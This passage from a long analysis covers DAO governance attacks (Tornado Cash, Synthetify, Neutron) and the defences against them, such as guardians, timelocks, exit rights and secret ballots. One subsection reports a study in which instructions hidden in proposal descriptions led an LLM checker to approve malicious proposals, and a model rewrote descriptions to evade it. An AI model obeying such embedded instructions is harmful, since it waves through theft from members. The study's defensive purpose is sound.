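*Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) found that about 90% of 25,051 proposals lacked a description consistent with their code. In 16,497 of them, the text did not describe the code at all. Most of those came from one platform, Aragon.

Estimates depend heavily on how much detail a description must contain. About 75% of proposals on the voting website Tally failed an automatic test used by Ma's team, which checked the text for every function, address and amount. Cai's reviewers, who accepted anything a reader could reasonably infer, found a mismatch in only 23% of a similar set.

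In the larger set of 10,190 proposals, Cai and colleagues confirmed 544 mismatches and judged 475 of them careless rather than malicious. Careless descriptions still help attackers, because members get used to approving vague text. One attacker took 90 ether through a proposal that passed with only the letter "a" as its description.

It is easier to show that a proposal's description and code don't match than to show malice. At Fei DAO, a proposal described the sale of vlAURA, a locked token, but its code transferred administrative control of a contract. Cai's team classes this as an attempted takeover and reports that the project confirmed it. But if the contract held the locked tokens, transferring control may have been the way to deliver them to the buyer.

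According to the same paper, mismatch was central to 26 of 33 known attacks on DAOs, and those 26 caused losses of about $201 million. These figures probably overstate the effect of deception. Most of the losses came from Beanstalk, whose attacker disguised the theft as a donation to Ukraine but won with borrowed votes. An attacker with a majority doesn't need to mislead anyone, although a harmless-looking description may delay detection.

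### Tornado Cash

Holders of the TORN token govern Tornado Cash, a service that hides where money came from. On 20 May 2023 they approved an upgrade that was supposedly the same as an earlier one, according to The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance*. Feichtinger and colleagues explain that the new proposal, unlike the earlier one, contained code that let it delete itself. After the vote, the attacker used that code and put a malicious program in the proposal's place. The code that ran was therefore not what holders had voted for, as Blockworks' *Hijacker's Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?* points out.

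The replacement gave the attacker 1.2 million votes and control of the DAO. An analyst quoted in The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023) calculated that the attacker stole 483,000 TORN and exchanged most of it for about $890,000 of ether. Some of the ether then went through Tornado Cash. OpenZeppelin (2023) puts the theft at about $750,000 and the amount at risk at $275 million. The attacker soon proposed giving back control, and the DAO agreed on 26 May by 517,000 votes to none.

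The harmful code arrived later, so a voter who compared the description with the code's immediate effects might have found nothing wrong. The warning sign was that the code could change. Ma and colleagues checked about 120,000 programs that proposals had called and found none that someone could still delete and replace in this way. But 1,172 of them had no published source code, so members had little chance of understanding what those programs did.

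### Synthetify

The attacker who took the Synthetify DAO's funds didn't need a convincing proposal description, because nobody else was reading the proposals. The attacker first bought more of the governance token than the DAO's three biggest holders had. Feichtinger and colleagues report that the attacker then made more than 20 filler proposals over two months, each open for seven days, and that nobody else voted on any of them. The next proposal contained code that withdrew the DAO's funds, and it passed unopposed on 17 October 2023.

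Blockworks' *DAO on Solana loses $230K after 'attack proposal' goes unnoticed* (2023) reports only ten identical-looking proposals, nine of them empty. Either way, the empty proposals could have both hidden the malicious one and tested whether anyone was watching. The test was probably more useful, since the DAO was so inactive.

Many DAOs let each account have only one open proposal at a time. With seven-day votes, this limit would still have allowed about eight proposals in two months, enough for the same test. Feichtinger's group adds that an attacker can get around the limit by moving tokens between accounts. Some DAOs are trying fixed voting dates, such as once a month, so that members know when to check for proposals.

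UMA, a service whose token holders vote to settle disputed facts, added a way to remove proposals that look like spam. Another UMA rule takes tokens from voters who are absent or in the minority and gives those tokens to the majority (OpenZeppelin, 2022). This gives holders a reason to vote, but also to vote as they expect others to, whether or not they have read the question.

Other DAOs pass proposals automatically unless enough members object. Ballandies, Spychiger and colleagues (2026) note in *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* that this reduces voter fatigue but may let contentious proposals through with too little scrutiny. Under such a rule, the Synthetify attacker would not have needed to meet a quorum.

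After the theft, Solana's co-founder Anatoly Yakovenko argued that DAOs need councils with a veto. Blockworks asked how a council would have helped when nobody noticed the proposal. Yakovenko replied, "Pay the council to pay attention!"

### Votes recorded the wrong way round

Members can also read a proposal correctly and still cast the wrong vote. From 30 April to 19 August 2021, a fault in Tally's website changed some "against" votes to "for" votes. Users had to approve each vote the website prepared, but its format made the error hard to see.

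The fault came to light during a dispute at Uniswap over a request for up to $25 million of its governance token to fund data analysis. The Defiant's *Uniswap Proposal Stirs Up Controversy in DeFi on DAO Fund Management* reports that the fifth- and ninth-largest votes in favour came from people who had meant to vote against. They couldn't correct their votes, because a vote on the blockchain is final. Their votes didn't decide the result, because one of the two cancelled the proposal. According to Tally, others could cancel it because the proposer's voting weight had fallen below the required threshold.

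Feichtinger and colleagues found no evidence that the fault changed any result, but many voters depend on the same website. When Tally later asked Uniswap for funding, it said its site had handled an average of 55.2% of the DAO's votes on the blockchain over six months.

Errors are easier to correct when votes are counted off the blockchain. A faulty update once made Snapshot calculate voting power from current balances instead of those in the snapshot. Members of one DAO noticed within five hours. Snapshot Labs' *Postmortem on voting power incident* says that the company fixed the fault the next day and recalculated the affected votes, and that no final result changed in the DAOs it had verified.

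### Checking proposals before the vote

A simulation runs a proposal on a copy of the blockchain and records what it does. Uniswap Labs' *Adding a "Seatbelt" to Secure Governance Proposals* (2022) introduced Seatbelt, a tool that simulates and tests proposals and publishes a report before the vote. Tally later added Seatbelt's results to Uniswap's proposal pages, where voters can see which checks passed, failed or raised warnings, beside a readable account of the changes. Tally's *Seatbelt for Governance* says the tool also covers Compound and ENS, and anyone can run it and get the same report. This seems to contradict Cai and colleagues, who write that the simulations on Tally come from the proposer and that voters can't verify them. Their criticism may still apply to DAOs without Seatbelt.

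Cai's team built a simulator that works across many DAOs. For each proposal, it copies the blockchain as it stood just after submission and replays votes from accounts that have voted before until the proposal passes. It then moves the clock past any waiting period and executes the proposal's code. This worked for 89.3% of the 10,190 proposals. The result shows what the code would do under those conditions, so it can miss an attack like the one on Tornado Cash, where the code changed later.

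Checks have caught some bad proposals in time. On 5 January 2024, monitoring software from the security firm BlockSec flagged a proposal to take 477 ether, then worth more than $1 million, from Loot DAO. The firm posted a public warning within an hour, and the proposal failed five days later. This account comes from BlockSec, which sells the software, and members might have stopped the proposal without the warning. Cai and colleagues list the case among nine "previously unreported" ones, despite BlockSec's public warning.

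A proposal containing an honest mistake came closer to passing at ENS in March 2022. According to *Postmortem EP9 deployment*, a developer posted the proposal for a vote, and less than three hours later a colleague noticed that the new pricing program was returning a premium of zero for every name. The developer found the cause with a simulation tool the next day and asked delegates to vote against the proposal.

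In 2021 members missed two serious errors. Tally reported that a Uniswap proposal that upgraded the voting system contained a flaw that could have stopped later proposals from working. At Compound, a faulty upgrade paid out far too many rewards. Shortly before the repair, Tally put the loss at roughly 190,000 COMP, or $60 million. Both errors came before Seatbelt, so they are evidence of the need for such tools rather than of their failure.

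Paid reviewers can look for things a simulation misses, such as code that may change later. Ronghui Gu, co-founder of the auditing firm CertiK, told Fortune (2023) that outside audits help prevent takeovers, but that auditing every proposal is expensive and slows voting. A reviewer's warning also helps only if voters act on it. Compound's paid adviser spotted the danger in 2024, but The Defiant's *Compound Governance Attack Reveals Inherent Vulnerabilities of DAOs* reports that appeals for members to unite against the proposal failed.

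### AI tools that read proposals for voters

Language models can read far more proposals than a paid reviewer. Messias and Ide used GPT-5 to sort 3,981 governance proposals by topic and importance. Labels like these could help members decide what to read, but a dangerous proposal labelled as minor might get even less attention.

Other tools recommend a decision. *QOC DAO* (2025) compared AI verdicts with past votes at one organisation, PowerDAO. GPT-5-mini approved 8 proposals that members had rejected and rejected 38 that they had approved. An earlier model, which the paper calls GPT-4-mini, approved 20 and rejected 14. The paper treats a mistaken approval as ten times as costly as a mistaken rejection, which gives GPT-5-mini the better score:

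10 × 8 + 38 = 118, against 10 × 20 + 14 = 214.

GPT-5-mini disagreed with members more often overall, but members' decisions are a poor answer key if they hadn't read the proposals.

Cai and colleagues tested models on a narrower task with a clearer answer, checking whether a proposal's description accounts for everything its code does. They first asked eight models whether each of 144 proposals contained hidden or malicious behaviour. The models caught between 35% and 79% of the mismatches, and Claude Fable 5, one of the newest models tested, caught the fewest. The researchers then told each model to go through the code's actions one by one and quote the words in the description that justified each action. Every model improved, catching between 83% and 99% of the mismatches, and Claude Fable 5 caught 86%.

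The full system also requires explicit wording for risky actions, such as a named recipient or an amount for a transfer. On 3,864 proposals, it caught 98.3% of the 893 mismatches, missing about 15. Of its warnings, 81.7% were correct and about 200 were false alarms, mostly about honest proposals with vague descriptions. Cai's team recommends using the system to choose proposals for human review, not to accept or reject them automatically.

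Because the proposer writes the description, it can contain text meant to mislead the tool. In the same study, hiding a single type of instruction in malicious descriptions led an unprotected checker to approve up to 60% of them. When the researchers marked the description as untrusted and told the model never to follow instructions inside it, the attacks' success rate fell to 4%.

Vague or misleading wording was harder to stop. In tests, a language model rewrote malicious descriptions to get past the checker. About 20% of attempts succeeded when the model had only the published method, and about 30% when it had the checker's exact instructions. Adding rules based on earlier attacks did not help against new ones.

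These success rates may understate how often attacks got past the checker, because an attack also counted as stopped if the checker missed it but a simulated voter learned of the risky recipient or amount. The attacker, checker and voter were all GPT-4o, an older model, so the test doesn't show how a current checker would fare against a current attacker, or whether human voters would notice what the simulated voter noticed.

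## Delays, vetoes and emergency halts

A warning about a bad proposal helps only if somebody can still stop it. At Compound the warning came in time, but the opponents lacked the votes. Beanstalk's creators could have switched off voting, but the attack was over in seconds. DAOs have tried to solve both problems by delaying when a decision takes effect and by letting someone other than the voters cancel it.

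### Waiting after the vote

A timelock is a program that holds a DAO's powers, such as the right to spend its treasury. When a proposal passes, its actions go into a queue, and the timelock carries them out only after a set delay. During the delay, opponents can look for a way to stop the decision.

In a July 2026 paper on 48 DAOs chosen in May 2024, Pahari and colleagues found that many had little or no such wait. Of the 24 that voted on the blockchain, nine had no delay and the rest waited between one and three days.

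Three days is usually too short for members to reverse a decision by voting again. At Compound, a new proposal takes at least a week, so it could not stop a decision that takes effect in two days. A DAO could make its timelock longer than its whole voting process, but it would then have to wait just as long to fix a program that was losing money, as Compound's was in 2021.

A short delay helps most when a guardian can cancel the pending action. Term Finance had a delay but, as BlockSec notes, no guardian, so the delay only postponed the theft. Compound had no guardian in July 2024 either, but its two-day delay gave both sides time to reach a settlement.

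In the study, eleven DAOs set a delay of one to seven days between a proposal and the start of voting, and eight had none.

### Changing how a vote ends

Angle, Origin and Frax, three DAOs that issue digital currencies, try to discourage late voting by adding two days to a vote if it reaches its quorum near the deadline.

This rule would have applied to Compound's third vote on the Golden Boys' request, which reached its quorum only in the last 34 minutes. Two more days might well have brought back the members who had opposed the first proposal but not the third.

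The extension depends on the quorum, though, so once a proposal has met it, a late block of votes can reverse the result without moving the deadline.

Lido, a service that pools customers' ether and earns rewards on it, allows only votes against a proposal on the last day of voting. Supporters have to cast all their votes before then, so opponents know exactly how many they need to defeat it. The rule favours the status quo, because a large holder who dislikes a useful proposal can wait until the last day to vote against it, when its supporters can no longer respond. For a DAO worried about losing its treasury, that is probably a good trade-off, since members can bring back a blocked proposal but may never recover stolen money.

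Pahari's team thinks either rule would probably have defeated the Compound attack. Only four of the 48 DAOs had either rule. Neither would have saved Synthetify, because nobody there was reading the proposals.

### Guardians

A guardian can cancel a proposal at any time before it executes, even after it has passed. The guardian is typically a committee whose members each hold a key, and a minimum number of them must sign to cancel a proposal. Eleven of the 24 DAOs that voted on the blockchain had a guardian. In the DAOs that vote on Snapshot, the committee that carries out decisions can block a proposal by not carrying it out.

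A passed proposal may be cancelled for reasons other than an attack. Someone may find a mistake after the vote, or market conditions may have changed. At Aave, nine proposals were cancelled after passing.

At Venus, another lending service, a majority of the votes cast favoured a proposal to take control of the treasury, but the guardian cancelled it. Pahari and colleagues use the case to illustrate both sides of this power, since the guardian protected the money by overruling the vote. Whether it also protected the members depends on what those who hadn't voted would have wanted, which a guardian can only guess. YAM's team had strong grounds for cancelling the takeover proposal of 2022, but a guardian at Compound would have faced a harder choice, because the Golden Boys said they were making an investment.

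Yuan Finance had a guardian too, but it did not cancel the malicious proposal, and the attack succeeded. Pahari's team concludes that guardians must monitor every open proposal. Yakovenko had this problem in mind when he suggested paying councils to stay attentive.

Pahari and colleagues argue that a guardian like the one Compound's members appointed after the 2024 attack would have discouraged the attackers from trying in the first place. How much a guardian discourages attackers depends on how cheap the votes are. If a guardian stops a share *g* of all attempts, capture still pays on average when

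(1 − g) × V > (A − R) + E.

BonkDAO's attacker spent about $4.4 million to gain access to $20 million. Ignoring token resale and other costs, a guardian would have had to stop more than 78% of such attempts to make them unprofitable. At Neutron, where someone gained access to $9.5 million with $20,200 of tokens, the threshold is 99.8%. The real thresholds are higher, because a cancelled attack may leave the token's price intact, and the attacker can then sell the tokens for most of what they cost. A guardian can protect a DAO whose votes are very cheap, but it probably can't deter attackers.

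### What ten attacks can show

The best evidence for guardians comes from the ten known attacks in which, by the study's count, someone acquired tokens in order to win a vote. Five failed, and in each of those a trusted party could cancel the proposal or refuse to carry it out. Of the five that succeeded, the study mentions such a party only at Yuan Finance. If the other four had none, the cases divide like this:

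| | Attack failed | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Someone could cancel or refuse | 5 | 1 |
| Nobody could | 0 | 4 |

Attacks failed in five of the six DAOs with a trusted party and succeeded in all four without one. If chance alone decided which five of the ten attacks failed, all five failures would fall in the trusted-party group 2.4% of the time (6 of 252 possible combinations). Counting equally lopsided results in the opposite direction doubles that to 4.8%. The pattern is unlikely to be pure luck, but the size of the effect is almost unknown. The 83% failure rate for attacks on DAOs with a trusted party has a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to nearly 100%.

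The survey by Feichtinger and colleagues, which supplied the study's incidents, also covers two failed attacks on Indexed Finance. It attributes both escapes to luck and unorthodox proposals, and mentions no guardian. That is hard to reconcile with the study's finding that a trusted party was involved in every failed attack, unless Pahari's team left Indexed Finance out of the ten. Adding the two attacks to the table as failures without a guardian would raise the 4.8% to about 24%, leaving little evidence of a link between guardians and failed attacks.

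The ten cases are not a random sample either. DAOs with a guardian may also have more staff and more attentive members, who could have stopped the attacks in other ways. The study reports that a trusted party could have stepped in at each of the five, but does not show that one did. The data could also understate how much guardians help, because they don't record attackers who avoid guarded DAOs.

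The case for guardians therefore depends more on how they work than on this count. An attentive guardian can cancel a proposal however many votes the attacker has, while a late extension or a higher quorum cannot guarantee that the proposal will fail.

The study counted 15 DAOs, out of 48, where nobody could stop a malicious proposal. Its other figures imply 13, since they show 11 guardians among 24 DAOs. The difference probably arises because two DAOs each run two voting procedures, one with a guardian and one without, and the count of 15 includes the unguarded procedures. In seven DAOs, buyers could vote with new tokens soon after purchase, nothing discouraged late voting, and nobody could cancel a proposal. Some of these seven may have changed their rules since.

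### Alarms from outside

Members can sometimes stop an attack without a guardian if they hear of it while voting is still open. In August 2026 Binance's monitoring software flagged a proposal that seemed designed to give someone access to a DAO's treasury of about $1.2 million. Faridi reports that fewer than 48 hours remained before it could take effect. Binance told the project's team to gather votes against it, and asked other exchanges that listed the token to suspend deposits. Members then rejected the proposal.

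The suspension was a second line of defence. If the proposal had passed, the attacker would have found it harder to sell stolen tokens, which lowers the value of an attack. The suspension also stopped honest customers from depositing the token that day.

The account comes from Binance, which has not named the DAO, so outsiders can't check how close the attack came to succeeding or whether members would have noticed it anyway. *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026), by the security firm Hypernative, describes a similar case. Like Binance, Hypernative has an interest in telling the story. According to Hypernative, one of its customers caught a proposal aimed at a token issued through Reserve, a platform for digital currencies, and voters rejected it within 24 hours. The proposal was nearly identical to the one that later emptied BonkDAO's treasury.

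Both stories are plausible and fit what happened at Loot DAO in 2024. But all three DAOs still had enough active voters to respond, while on Neutron such voters were either missing or responded too late.

### Halting a blockchain

Neutron is one of the linked blockchains in the Cosmos network. On 22 September 2026, a vote of its token holders approved a proposal called "AI Agent Takeover", though no published report says that an AI agent took part. According to Whale Alert's *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage following attacker stake* (2026), an attacker activated newly bought votes 12 minutes before an expedited vote closed. A snapshot of voting power at the start of the vote would have excluded those tokens.

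The proposal gave the attacker control of two applications, Astroport and Drop. Toon (2026), in *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack*, values the assets taken at $4.9 million from Astroport and $4.4 million from Drop. The attacker began moving the money to other blockchains, and the people running those chains tried to stop the transfers.

A blockchain depends on validators, the operators whose computers check transactions and add new blocks. If enough of them stop, no transaction goes through. Neutron's validators halted their chain first, trapping about $5 million. The attacker had already moved some of the money to the Cosmos Hub, the network's central chain, so the Hub's validators halted it too, securing more than $2.2 million in ATOM, the Hub's own currency. About $1.8 million had already reached Ethereum, where these validators had no power, and another $300,000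 was stuck on the way.

During the halt, the validators agreed to remove the ATOM from the attacker's account. White, whose sources include the Cosmos Hub's report on its forum, writes that about 1.73 million ATOM went to an account controlled jointly by companies that run validators. Whale Alert gives 1.23 million. The $300,000 due back from the blocked transfer would be worth about 160,000 ATOM, which is too little to explain the difference.

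The halts kept about 80% of the money from the attacker, far more than members recovered at BonkDAO or Term. But the attacker still got $1.8 million, 89 times what they had paid for the votes, so an attacker who expected the same response would have a strong financial reason to try again.

The rescue also affected other people. Nobody could use the Hub for 24 hours and 48 minutes, although the attacker had exploited no fault in the Hub itself. None of the reports estimates the cost of the outage. Halts of this length are not unusual in the Cosmos network. A month earlier, a software flaw had led several of its chains to stop, and one of them, MANTRA, was down for about 30 hours, according to Whale Alert's *Cosmos EVM security incident prompts multiple chains to halt* (2026).

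Validators who can agree to stop a chain and move one account's money could also take an innocent user's. Arbitrum limits this danger by dividing the power. On 30 October 2026, after thieves had robbed Binance, Arbitrum's Security Council used its emergency powers to move 8,426 ether and about 74.6 million ARB from accounts linked to the theft to an address where nobody could spend them. The Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026) reports that only a vote of the whole DAO could release the money, and that Binance expected the process to take about 49 days. By December the vote had met its quorum, with 160.6 million ARB in favour against a required 150 million (CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026)).

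Seven weeks is a long time for the rightful owner to wait, but the delay does much less harm once the money is frozen. A vote is too slow for the freeze itself. *Legitimate Overrides*, a post on the Ethereum Research forum, compares how quickly different groups contained attacks. The median was about 30 minutes for small groups of keyholders and about 90 minutes for bodies such as security councils, while votes on the blockchain took days. The post also puts the success rate of interventions at 10.9% in 2024 and 82.5% in 2025. However, it focuses on hacks, which usually come without warning. A guardian facing a hostile proposal often has days to act, and the main difficulty is noticing the proposal.

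### The guardian as a target

If a DAO gives a few people power over its decisions, attackers can bribe, threaten or impersonate those people. In 2026, for example, attackers got into the trading service Drift through its administrative rights, without needing a vote, according to *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), a review of recent thefts by the law firm Travers Smith.

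A guardian also undermines the purpose of a DAO, which is to let members decide. It can cancel anything they pass, including proposals that are merely inconvenient for the founders who chose it. Pahari's team considers oversight badly needed where votes execute automatically, but also says that veto power cripples the promise of decentralised governance.

The danger depends on what the guardian can do. Drift's administrators had powers that attackers could use to take money. If a guardian's only special right is to cancel proposals, an attacker who corrupts it still has to win a vote, which makes the attack harder.

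A corrupt guardian could still block everything. If a committee has n members and c of them must sign to cancel, then c corrupt members can block any proposal, while an attacker who wants to prevent a cancellation has to win over

n − c + 1

members. With seven members and four signatures, both numbers are four. Requiring only two signatures raises the number an attacker must win over to six, but then any two members can paralyse the DAO. Since a blocked proposal is usually easier to put right than a stolen treasury, a low threshold seems the better choice for a power that can only cancel.

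The worst form of obstruction is a guardian cancelling a proposal to remove it. An expiry date solves this by ending the guardian's power on a fixed day unless members vote to renew it. However, a shrinking DAO may be unable to renew even a guardian that everyone wants. In October 2026, 11 DAOs had quorums larger than all their delegated votes, so they could not have passed a renewal. They would have lost their guardian at a time when their neglect made them attractive to attackers.

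Elections let members replace a guardian that has served them badly. SuperRare, a digital art market, regularly elects the people who hold the keys to its treasury and checks the candidates' identities, so that the authorities could prosecute anyone who abused the position. But the tokens that decide proposals also decide these elections, and blockful's purchase of votes at Arbitrum showed that a candidate can try to buy a seat. An attacker would usually need several seats, and other members would have until the next hostile proposal to notice that seats had been bought.

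Serving as a guardian can also expose honest people to legal risk. Before asking Arbitrum's members to release its money, Binance promised that three of its companies would compensate the council's members, without limit, for claims arising from the transfer. Few DAOs could offer their own guardians that much protection.

SuperRare and another DAO, Cow Protocol, have used a system that relies less on a committee. Anyone can put down a deposit and state the result of a vote held off the blockchain. Anyone who disagrees can put down a deposit too. The token holders of a different project, UMA, then decide who is right, and whoever is wrong loses their deposit. This stops a committee from ignoring a result it dislikes, but it does little to prevent capture. If an attacker has won the vote by buying tokens, the stated result is correct, and UMA's holders have no reason to reject it.

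Lido has instead given a veto to its customers. They deposit ether and receive a token called stETH, but holders of another token, LDO, vote on how the service runs and could put the customers' money at risk. Under "dual governance", which Lido introduced in 2025, customers can object to a decision by locking up their stETH. If enough do, the decision takes longer to come into effect. If many more join, it cannot take effect until the objectors have had a chance to withdraw their ether.

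Giving customers a veto answers much of the case against guardians. The veto belongs to the people with the most to lose, and there is no small committee to corrupt. Anyone trying to block decisions for bad reasons would have to tie up a lot of their own money. However, customers can object to a dangerous decision only if they notice it, and Term's depositors did not notice theirs. Lido's customers have also had the veto for less than two years, which is a short time to test a defence against rare attacks.

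## Lock-ups, exit rights, secret ballots and identity checks

Guardians and delays stop individual proposals. DAOs have also tried to make capture less rewarding. Some lock up voters' tokens, let members leave with their share of the money, or limit what a vote can do. Others hide the ballots or count people instead of tokens.

### Lock-ups

Holders of CRV, the token of the exchange Curve, must lock it up to vote, for at most four years. Their voting weight is

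w = a × t/4,

where a is the number of tokens and t is the number of years left on the lock. Someone who locks 1,000 CRV for four years starts with 1,000 votes and has 500 two years later, unless they extend the lock. A one-year lock on the same tokens starts at 250 votes.

The rule targets raiders who buy tokens, win a vote and sell. They can't sell until the lock ends, when the tokens may be worth very little. A short lock avoids most of the wait but requires far more tokens, about 200 CRV per vote for a one-week lock.

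Locking may also have contributed to Curve's unusually high turnout by selecting for committed holders, but Curve's votes decide who receives rewards, which would give holders a good reason to vote even without locking.

Locking did not stop the trade in Curve's votes. It probably made hired votes more valuable by making it harder for projects to acquire their own. A project that wants a million votes of its own has to buy at least a million CRV, lock them for four years, and keep extending the lock to stay at full weight. It can instead pay other holders through Votium for their votes in a single round, without locking any tokens. Holders who can't sell their locked tokens also have a strong incentive to earn what they can from their votes.

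A lock does not make small holders less willing to sell their votes. It ensures that they still hold their tokens if the price falls, but that was already a premise of the earlier argument about them.

DxDAO went further and used voting tokens that nobody could transfer. Pahari and colleagues report that its largest voter had only about 5% of the voting power, and that it could safely let anyone make a proposal. A raider can't buy such tokens on an exchange, but can still pay members for their votes. The power to issue new tokens also becomes a more attractive target.

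### Leaving with a share

An exit right lets members take their share of the treasury and leave before a harmful decision takes effect, so an attacker gets only what remains. It protects only the members who are paying attention. In the earlier example, an attacker spent about $0.5 million on 5% of the tokens in a DAO with a $2 million treasury. If everyone else left in time, the attacker would be left with about $100,000 and a large loss. But if only the usual voters left, who also held 5%, the attacker would still get $1.9 million.

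Nouns DAO is the best-known test of exit rights. It auctions one cartoon portrait, called a Noun, every day and puts the proceeds into a treasury. Each Noun carries one vote. Nouns DAO's *Introducing Nouns Fork* (2023) set out a way for a minority to leave by putting their Nouns in escrow. Once 20% of all Nouns are in escrow, anyone can trigger a split, or fork, which creates a new DAO with a proportional share of the currency in the treasury. Other members then have about a week to join. The original DAO can't execute proposals during that time, so a raider can't empty the treasury while members are leaving.

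The designers knew that a raider could also join the split and attack the leavers again, so they let each member of the new DAO cash out individually. They kept this option out of the original DAO, and set the threshold at 20%, because they wanted exits to be rare and feared that people would abuse them for profit. Tally's *NounsDAO* reports a similar warning from Charlie Feng, who argued that a dishonest minority could use the fork to drain the treasury.

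By the summer of 2023, Nouns cost less than their share of the treasury. According to Blockworks' *Nouns DAO fork loses half its treasury in 3 days*, the lowest price fell below 30 ether in mid-August, and members who cashed out a month later received 35.5 ether per Noun. Someone who bought at 30 ether and cashed out made 18%. CoinDesk (2023) reported that traders were pushing up the price to profit from the gap, and that a well-known trader, DCFGod, owned 28 Nouns.

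The split took place on 15 September. Holders of 472 Nouns, more than half of the total, left with about $27 million. Within days, they had cashed out 294 of those Nouns. Fernau reports in *Nouns NFT Holders Opt To 'Rage Quit' Through New Fork* that five people cashed out 152 of the 294. About two-thirds of the original holders stayed, according to a member who was one of them. The new DAO never became a working community, and the original has split twice more.

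Many leavers objected to the DAO's spending, especially proposals to buy a rare digital portrait for millions of dollars. *Mapping Partisan Fault Lines Within DAOs* (Lloyd, Ó Broin and Harrigan, 2026) measured how often each pair of members had voted on opposite sides, and grouped members who tended to agree. Over the last 44 proposals before the split, 90% of the future leavers fell into one group, compared with 47% in randomised data. The study covers only regular voters, though, so it leaves out traders who bought Nouns and never voted. Nouns seems to have had both a dissatisfied faction and a group of traders who profited from the faction's departure.

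Eschenbaum and Greber (2025), in *Repeated Auctions with Speculators*, modelled when this trade pays. A speculator who expects a split in d days values a Noun at

δᵈ × S/N,

where S is the expected treasury, N is the number of Nouns, and δ is a number slightly below 1 that reflects the cost of waiting. In one simulation with a 20% threshold, speculators were certain to force a split when each Noun's share of the starting treasury was twice the most that any ordinary member would pay. When each share was worth only half the most that a member would pay, they stayed away.

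A higher threshold, a tax on leavers or a delayed payout makes speculation less profitable. In the model, capping the payout at the price the member originally paid removes the profit. All these measures also weaken the protection for honest members. Under the cap, a member who paid 5 ether for a Noun whose share has grown to 35 ether would get back only 5 on leaving, and the other 30 would be left to a raider. Eschenbaum and Greber add that the cap would be technically difficult to implement and would complicate resale.

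DigixDAO's dissolution avoided the conflict between members who leave and those who stay, because everyone left at once. The company behind it, Digix, sold tokens backed by gold, and offered the vote after members asked for a clean break. CoinDesk's *DigixDAO Votes to Liquidate $64M Treasury* reports that over 95% supported the plan, with only 52 votes cast, and that holders received 0.19 ether per token. Digix opposed the plan but abstained. *DigixDAO* (2020), a case study of the vote, found that traders profited here too, by up to about 48%. Their gains cost the remaining holders nothing, since every token received the same payout.

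### What leavers can't take with them

DigixDAO was easy to divide because its treasury was ether and the gold business belonged to a separate company. Feichtinger and colleagues doubt that a split would work for a DAO that runs something like a lending service. Members who leave can copy the program, but can't take half of each loan or make the customers follow them. Opponents of Justin Sun's takeover of Steem copied that blockchain and moved to the copy, but Sun kept the original.

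Nouns had the same problem in 2026. *Nouns Is Dead, Long Live Nouns* (Peaster, 2026), an opinion piece by a long-time supporter, describes how a few large holders blocked other members' proposals for months by abstaining, which kept those proposals below the quorum. In April, with only 10 voters, they passed their own proposal to set a minimum auction price of 2.8 ether, which they considered a Noun's share of the treasury. They argued that most bidders were speculators who had never voted.

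*Fake World Assets* (gami, 2026), a later proposal to the DAO, reports that by mid-August, 101 of the 102 auctions held under the new rule had ended without a bid. Newcomers had almost stopped joining through the auction, which protected the large holders' majority. Nouns DAO's *Make Nouns Bid Again!* (2026), a proposal to remove the minimum price, failed to reach the quorum.

Members who left with some ether would still have lost the daily auction, which for many was the point of the project. Leaving may not have been practical by then either. The prices in gami's proposal imply that a Noun sold for about 1.15 ether in August, less than half its share of the treasury. If traders had expected another payout soon, they would have bid the price up, as they did in 2023.

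### Limits on what a vote can do

A DAO can lower V, the value a vote can reach, by capping how much a proposal can spend or by giving members control of only a few settings. If BonkDAO had capped each proposal at 5% of its treasury, the attacker, who spent $4.4 million on votes, could have taken only about $1 million with one proposal. The attacker could have resold the tokens, but the profit would have been much less certain.

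The cap has to limit total payments over a period of time, because an attacker can make several proposals. Synthetify's attacker passed more than 20 filler proposals without opposition, and 20 payments of 5% would empty a treasury. With a limit of 5% a month, emptying it would take 20 months. The cap also fails if the same vote can raise it, replace the treasury's program or create new tokens, as the attacker did at Build Finance.

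gami's proposal is an example of a narrow grant of power. It would have let an operator manage 24 of the treasury's Nouns through a program that could send Nouns and money only back to the treasury. With a day of voting left, members opposed it by 309 votes to 114, so the design was not tested in practice.

Feichtinger's survey describes a related proposal by Eyal and Sirer to hold outgoing payments for about 24 hours and automatically reverse any that break a fixed rule, such as a maximum daily outflow. Such rules are hard to write, since one strict enough to stop a theft may also stop an urgent repayment. But unlike a guardian or an exit right, a spending cap works even when nobody is watching.

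### Ballots hidden until the close

In shielded voting, the voter's software encrypts each ballot, so nobody sees the running total until voting ends. A group of keyholders then releases the key that decrypts the ballots. Voters have to trust that too few keyholders will collude to read the ballots early, and that enough will take part when voting ends.

Hiding the running total during a vote is meant to counter late voting and herding. In Compound's third vote on the Golden Boys' request, some opponents may have stayed away because the running total made the proposal look certain to fail. If the total had been hidden, opponents could not have relied on it, and the group would not have known how many votes it needed. But the group could still have won by casting all its votes.

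Only one of the 48 DAOs in the study by Pahari and colleagues, the games project Illuvium, used shielded voting. It voted off the blockchain, where encryption is cheaper. Shielded voting of this kind does little against bribery, because the system publishes every vote afterwards and a seller can easily prove to a buyer how they voted.

### Ballots that leave no proof

MACI (Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure) grew out of a 2019 proposal by Vitalik Buterin. It is designed to make sold votes worthless to the buyer. Each voter registers a digital key and uses it to sign encrypted ballots, which go onto the blockchain. Only a coordinator can read the ballots. Voters can secretly replace their key at any time, and later ballots signed with the old key don't count. A seller can show the buyer a ballot, but the buyer can't tell whether the seller had already changed the key.

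When voting ends, the coordinator publishes the totals with a cryptographic proof that they match the valid ballots, without revealing any individual vote. The coordinator can't fake the result but could refuse to publish it. The coordinator can also read every ballot, so a corrupt one could tell a buyer which sellers voted as promised. The system assumes that voters control their own keys. A voter who hands over that control from the start, perhaps to a secure chip of the kind a Dark DAO would use, can no longer cheat the buyer.

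So far, MACI has been used mainly in grant rounds such as those of clr.fund, where donors' choices decide how to divide a pool of money. Nouns DAO paid three teams about $70,000 each in 2023 to research secret ballots, but the prototypes never became a product that members could use. In June 2026 it voted 150 to none against funding a new attempt. The developers wanted to use their own system, the Interfold, which replaces the single coordinator with a committee whose members must cooperate to reveal results.

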